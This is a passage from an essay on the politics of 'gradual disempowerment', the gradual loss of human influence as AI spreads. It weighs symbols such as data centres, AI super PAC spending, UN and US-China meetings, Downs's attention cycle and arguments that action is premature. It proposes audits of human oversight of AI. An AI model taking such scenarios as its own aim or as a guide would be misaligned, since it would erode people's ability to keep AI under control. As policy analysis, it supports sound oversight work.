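In the short run, shocks like this probably draw attention away from gradual disempowerment. They may still help later by creating institutions with broader uses. An auditor who inspects an AI company's security could also check how often its staff approve AI-written code without reading it.

### Slower symbols

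Labour's share of American income is on course to finish 2026 below half for the first time, and the government normally completes the year's figures the following spring. "Workers get less than half" would make a good headline, but it would be new only once, whereas the ozone hole gives journalists a new picture every year. Economists would also dispute whether AI caused the fall.

Data centres are easier to picture than gradual disempowerment. Participants in Buchanan's focus groups called them "soulless" buildings where "nobody actually works". That is close to what Kulveit and colleagues fear for the whole economy. Lundry's figures suggest that a concrete image matters to voters. Restrictions won an average of 76 per cent where the ballot used the words "data center" and 64 per cent where it did not. Five measures that only set up a procedure, such as a public vote on large developments,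 averaged 51 per cent. Most ideas for tracking gradual disempowerment, including audits of human oversight, are also procedures, so they may attract less support.

The weakness of data centres as a symbol is that people associate them with electricity bills. If bills fell, opposition might fall as well.

Government has produced at least one possible symbol of gradual disempowerment. In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, named an AI system called Diella as minister for public procurement. News outlets around the world covered the appointment, but mostly as a curiosity.

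### Campaigners and industry money

AI already has organised campaigners on several sides. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) identifies six political factions and reports that super PACs focused on AI spent $72.3 million on the midterms. Super PACs are funds that can spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. Funds that oppose strict regulation spent $27.9 million of the total, and funds that want more regulation spent $44.4 million.

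| Group | Main cause | Money | Recent record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | One federal AI law to override state laws | About $100 million in backing announced in 2025 | Lost heavily in competitive races |
| Public First | Stronger AI safety rules | $20 million from Anthropic in February 2026 | On the better-funded side in 2026 |
| Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance | Populist opposition to the AI industry | Part of the $44.4 million | All 11 candidates they opposed lost |
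| Future of Life Institute | Extreme risks from advanced AI | A 2021 gift then worth about $665 million | Organised a 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI development |
| AFL-CIO, the main US union federation | Jobs and rights at work | Dues from unions with nearly 15 million members | Began an AI programme in October 2025 |
| Common Sense Media | Children's safety | Donations and licensing fees | Backed a California chatbot bill that the governor vetoed in 2025 |

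The balance here is surprising, because on climate, industry outspent environmental groups on lobbying by about ten to one. But the $72.3 million leaves out lobbying and state elections, for which Meta set aside $65 million, according to The New York Times. AI companies also fund part of the campaign on both sides, since Anthropic gave money to Public First.

Most Republicans backed by AI super PACs lost, including the super PACs' biggest general election bet, in South Carolina (Stan 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Before the vote, Sledge (2026) reported in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that the super PACs had already changed tactics in response to a backlash from both parties. By White's count, the crypto and AI industries lost nine of the first twelve competitive races to be called (White 2026, *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*).

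These results are weaker evidence about AI than they seem. Crypto supplied about $170 million of the two industries' $250 million, according to White's *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (2026). Democrats also won both houses of Congress by wide margins, so many of the losing candidates would have lost anyway. Win rates are especially unreliable because funds choose their races. The crypto fund Fairshake claimed a win rate of about 92 per cent, but White found that it had won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite and only 10 of 18 competitive ones. The populists' perfect record may be misleading for the same reason.

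None of the groups in the table has gradual disempowerment as its main cause, and no sizeable campaign organisation seems to either. Research on it comes from a small network that includes Kulveit's group at Charles University in Prague. In 2024 the Future of Life Institute offered up to $4 million for projects on AI and concentrated power, a related problem in which a few people gain control.

Unions come closest in practice. In 2023 and 2024 the Teamsters, who represent many truck drivers, got bills through California's legislature that would have required a trained person in heavy driverless trucks. The governor vetoed both. Such a rule keeps employers dependent on human workers, and Kulveit and colleagues argue that much of people's influence comes from that dependence. But a union's first duty is to its members' pay and jobs, and it might reasonably give up the rule in return for generous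 compensation.

Unlike campaigners on antibiotic resistance, advocates of action on gradual disempowerment would have a visible opponent in Leading the Future and its donors. Disputes with opponents help keep a subject in the news.

### Meetings and deadlines

AI also has a crowded diplomatic calendar, but little of it is secure.

| Meeting or deadline | Date | What would bring it back? |
|---|---|---|
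| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | Geneva, July 2026; New York, May 2027 | A General Assembly resolution that makes it yearly |
| International AI summits | Four from 2023 to early 2026; Switzerland in 2027 | A government that offers to host |
| US-China dialogue on AI | Announced in September 2026 | The goodwill of both presidents |
| White House accord with AI companies | 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027 | Nothing, since each deadline falls once |
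| US congressional elections | Every two years | The Constitution |

Of the three international meetings, only the UN dialogue is required to recur. The UN panel's preliminary report, written for the first session, covered seven subjects, including democracy and individual autonomy, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). Gradual disempowerment would therefore fit the programme. But the dialogue cannot bind anyone, and UN agencies are competing for roles in AI while donors' contributions shrink, as Oweke describes in the Council on Foreign Relations article.

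Each host of an AI summit can change its focus. Britain held the first as a "safety" summit in 2023, France held an "action" summit in 2025, and India held an "impact" summit in 2026. The summits have continued through these changes, but a new host can drop a topic that mattered to the previous one.

The US-China dialogue is more fragile. American and Chinese officials held formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, but no regular series followed. After Presidents Trump and Xi met in November 2026, China said in its account that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". The American treasury secretary described an agreement about military decisions, but control over those is only a small part of what people could lose.

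President Trump and AI companies signed the White House accord in September 2026. Six companies have since agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December, and minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, according to Reuters. The commitments are voluntary, and unlike the Montreal Protocol, the accord has no schedule of limits that tighten unless governments agree otherwise.

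Elections may be the most dependable occasions for drawing attention to gradual disempowerment. *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* (Irwin, Hashim and Ford, 2026) describes the 2028 election as the one at which Americans will judge what politicians did about AI. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026) argues that AI did not decide most votes in 2026 but that strong legislation is now much more likely. A law could outlast the public mood that produced it, especially if it required regular reports, as the 1965 cigarette act did.

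### Would the attention last?

Downs expected the public to lose interest in problems that hurt only a minority, arise from arrangements that benefit many or powerful people, and lack excitement. The first condition fits the early stages of gradual disempowerment, when it would mostly hurt workers in jobs exposed to AI. Later, nearly everyone would lose influence, but as with climate change, few people could point to a loss of their own.

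The second condition fits gradual disempowerment very well. More than a billion people use AI, and some of the world's richest companies sell it. Like Downs's motorists, users would help cause the problem and would dislike the remedy.

The third condition applies to gradual disempowerment but not to AI in general. New models, lawsuits and break-ins will keep giving journalists something to report, but a loan officer who has stopped questioning the software won't. Attention to AI could therefore stay high for years while hardly any of it goes to people's loss of influence.

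Party politics could change this, since American concern about the climate has risen and fallen with what politicians say. So far, AI isn't strongly associated with either party. Daniller and colleagues found that 51 per cent of adults agreed with neither party on AI, the highest figure for any of 12 policy areas. This makes a bipartisan law easier to pass, but neither party has a settled reason to keep raising the issue.

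A loss of public attention would also do unusual damage because gradual disempowerment, unlike global warming, would weaken the unions, voters and others who might revive interest in it.

### Is it too early?

Many people would say that gradual disempowerment does not yet deserve a public campaign. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, and that people's work will increasingly consist of controlling it. If so, people would have time to adapt and would keep their influence. Even Bengio and colleagues, who take AI risks seriously, call the accumulation of such harms across society highly speculative.

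A campaign would also have drawbacks. It would compete for attention with children's safety and fraud, where there are already victims. It could also look parochial. *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026) reports that optimism about AI outweighs concern across 37 countries, but that worry is high in Western ones. And campaigners who predicted a date for the loss of human influence would risk repeating Ulrich's mistake about German forests.

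Campaigners also have no remedy to call for. Asked how policymakers could respond to workers' fears about AI, Mamo said he did not think a robust set of answers existed yet. In Kingdon's account, policymakers seldom reach a decision on a problem that has no plausible solution.

These are good reasons to avoid public alarm and sweeping restrictions for now, but weaker reasons to do nothing, because if Kulveit and colleagues are right, lost influence will be hard to win back. Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast also depends on people really controlling the AI systems they supervise. Auditors could start testing that control now at little cost. Keeling had already been recording carbon dioxide levels for thirty years when climate change became a major political issue.
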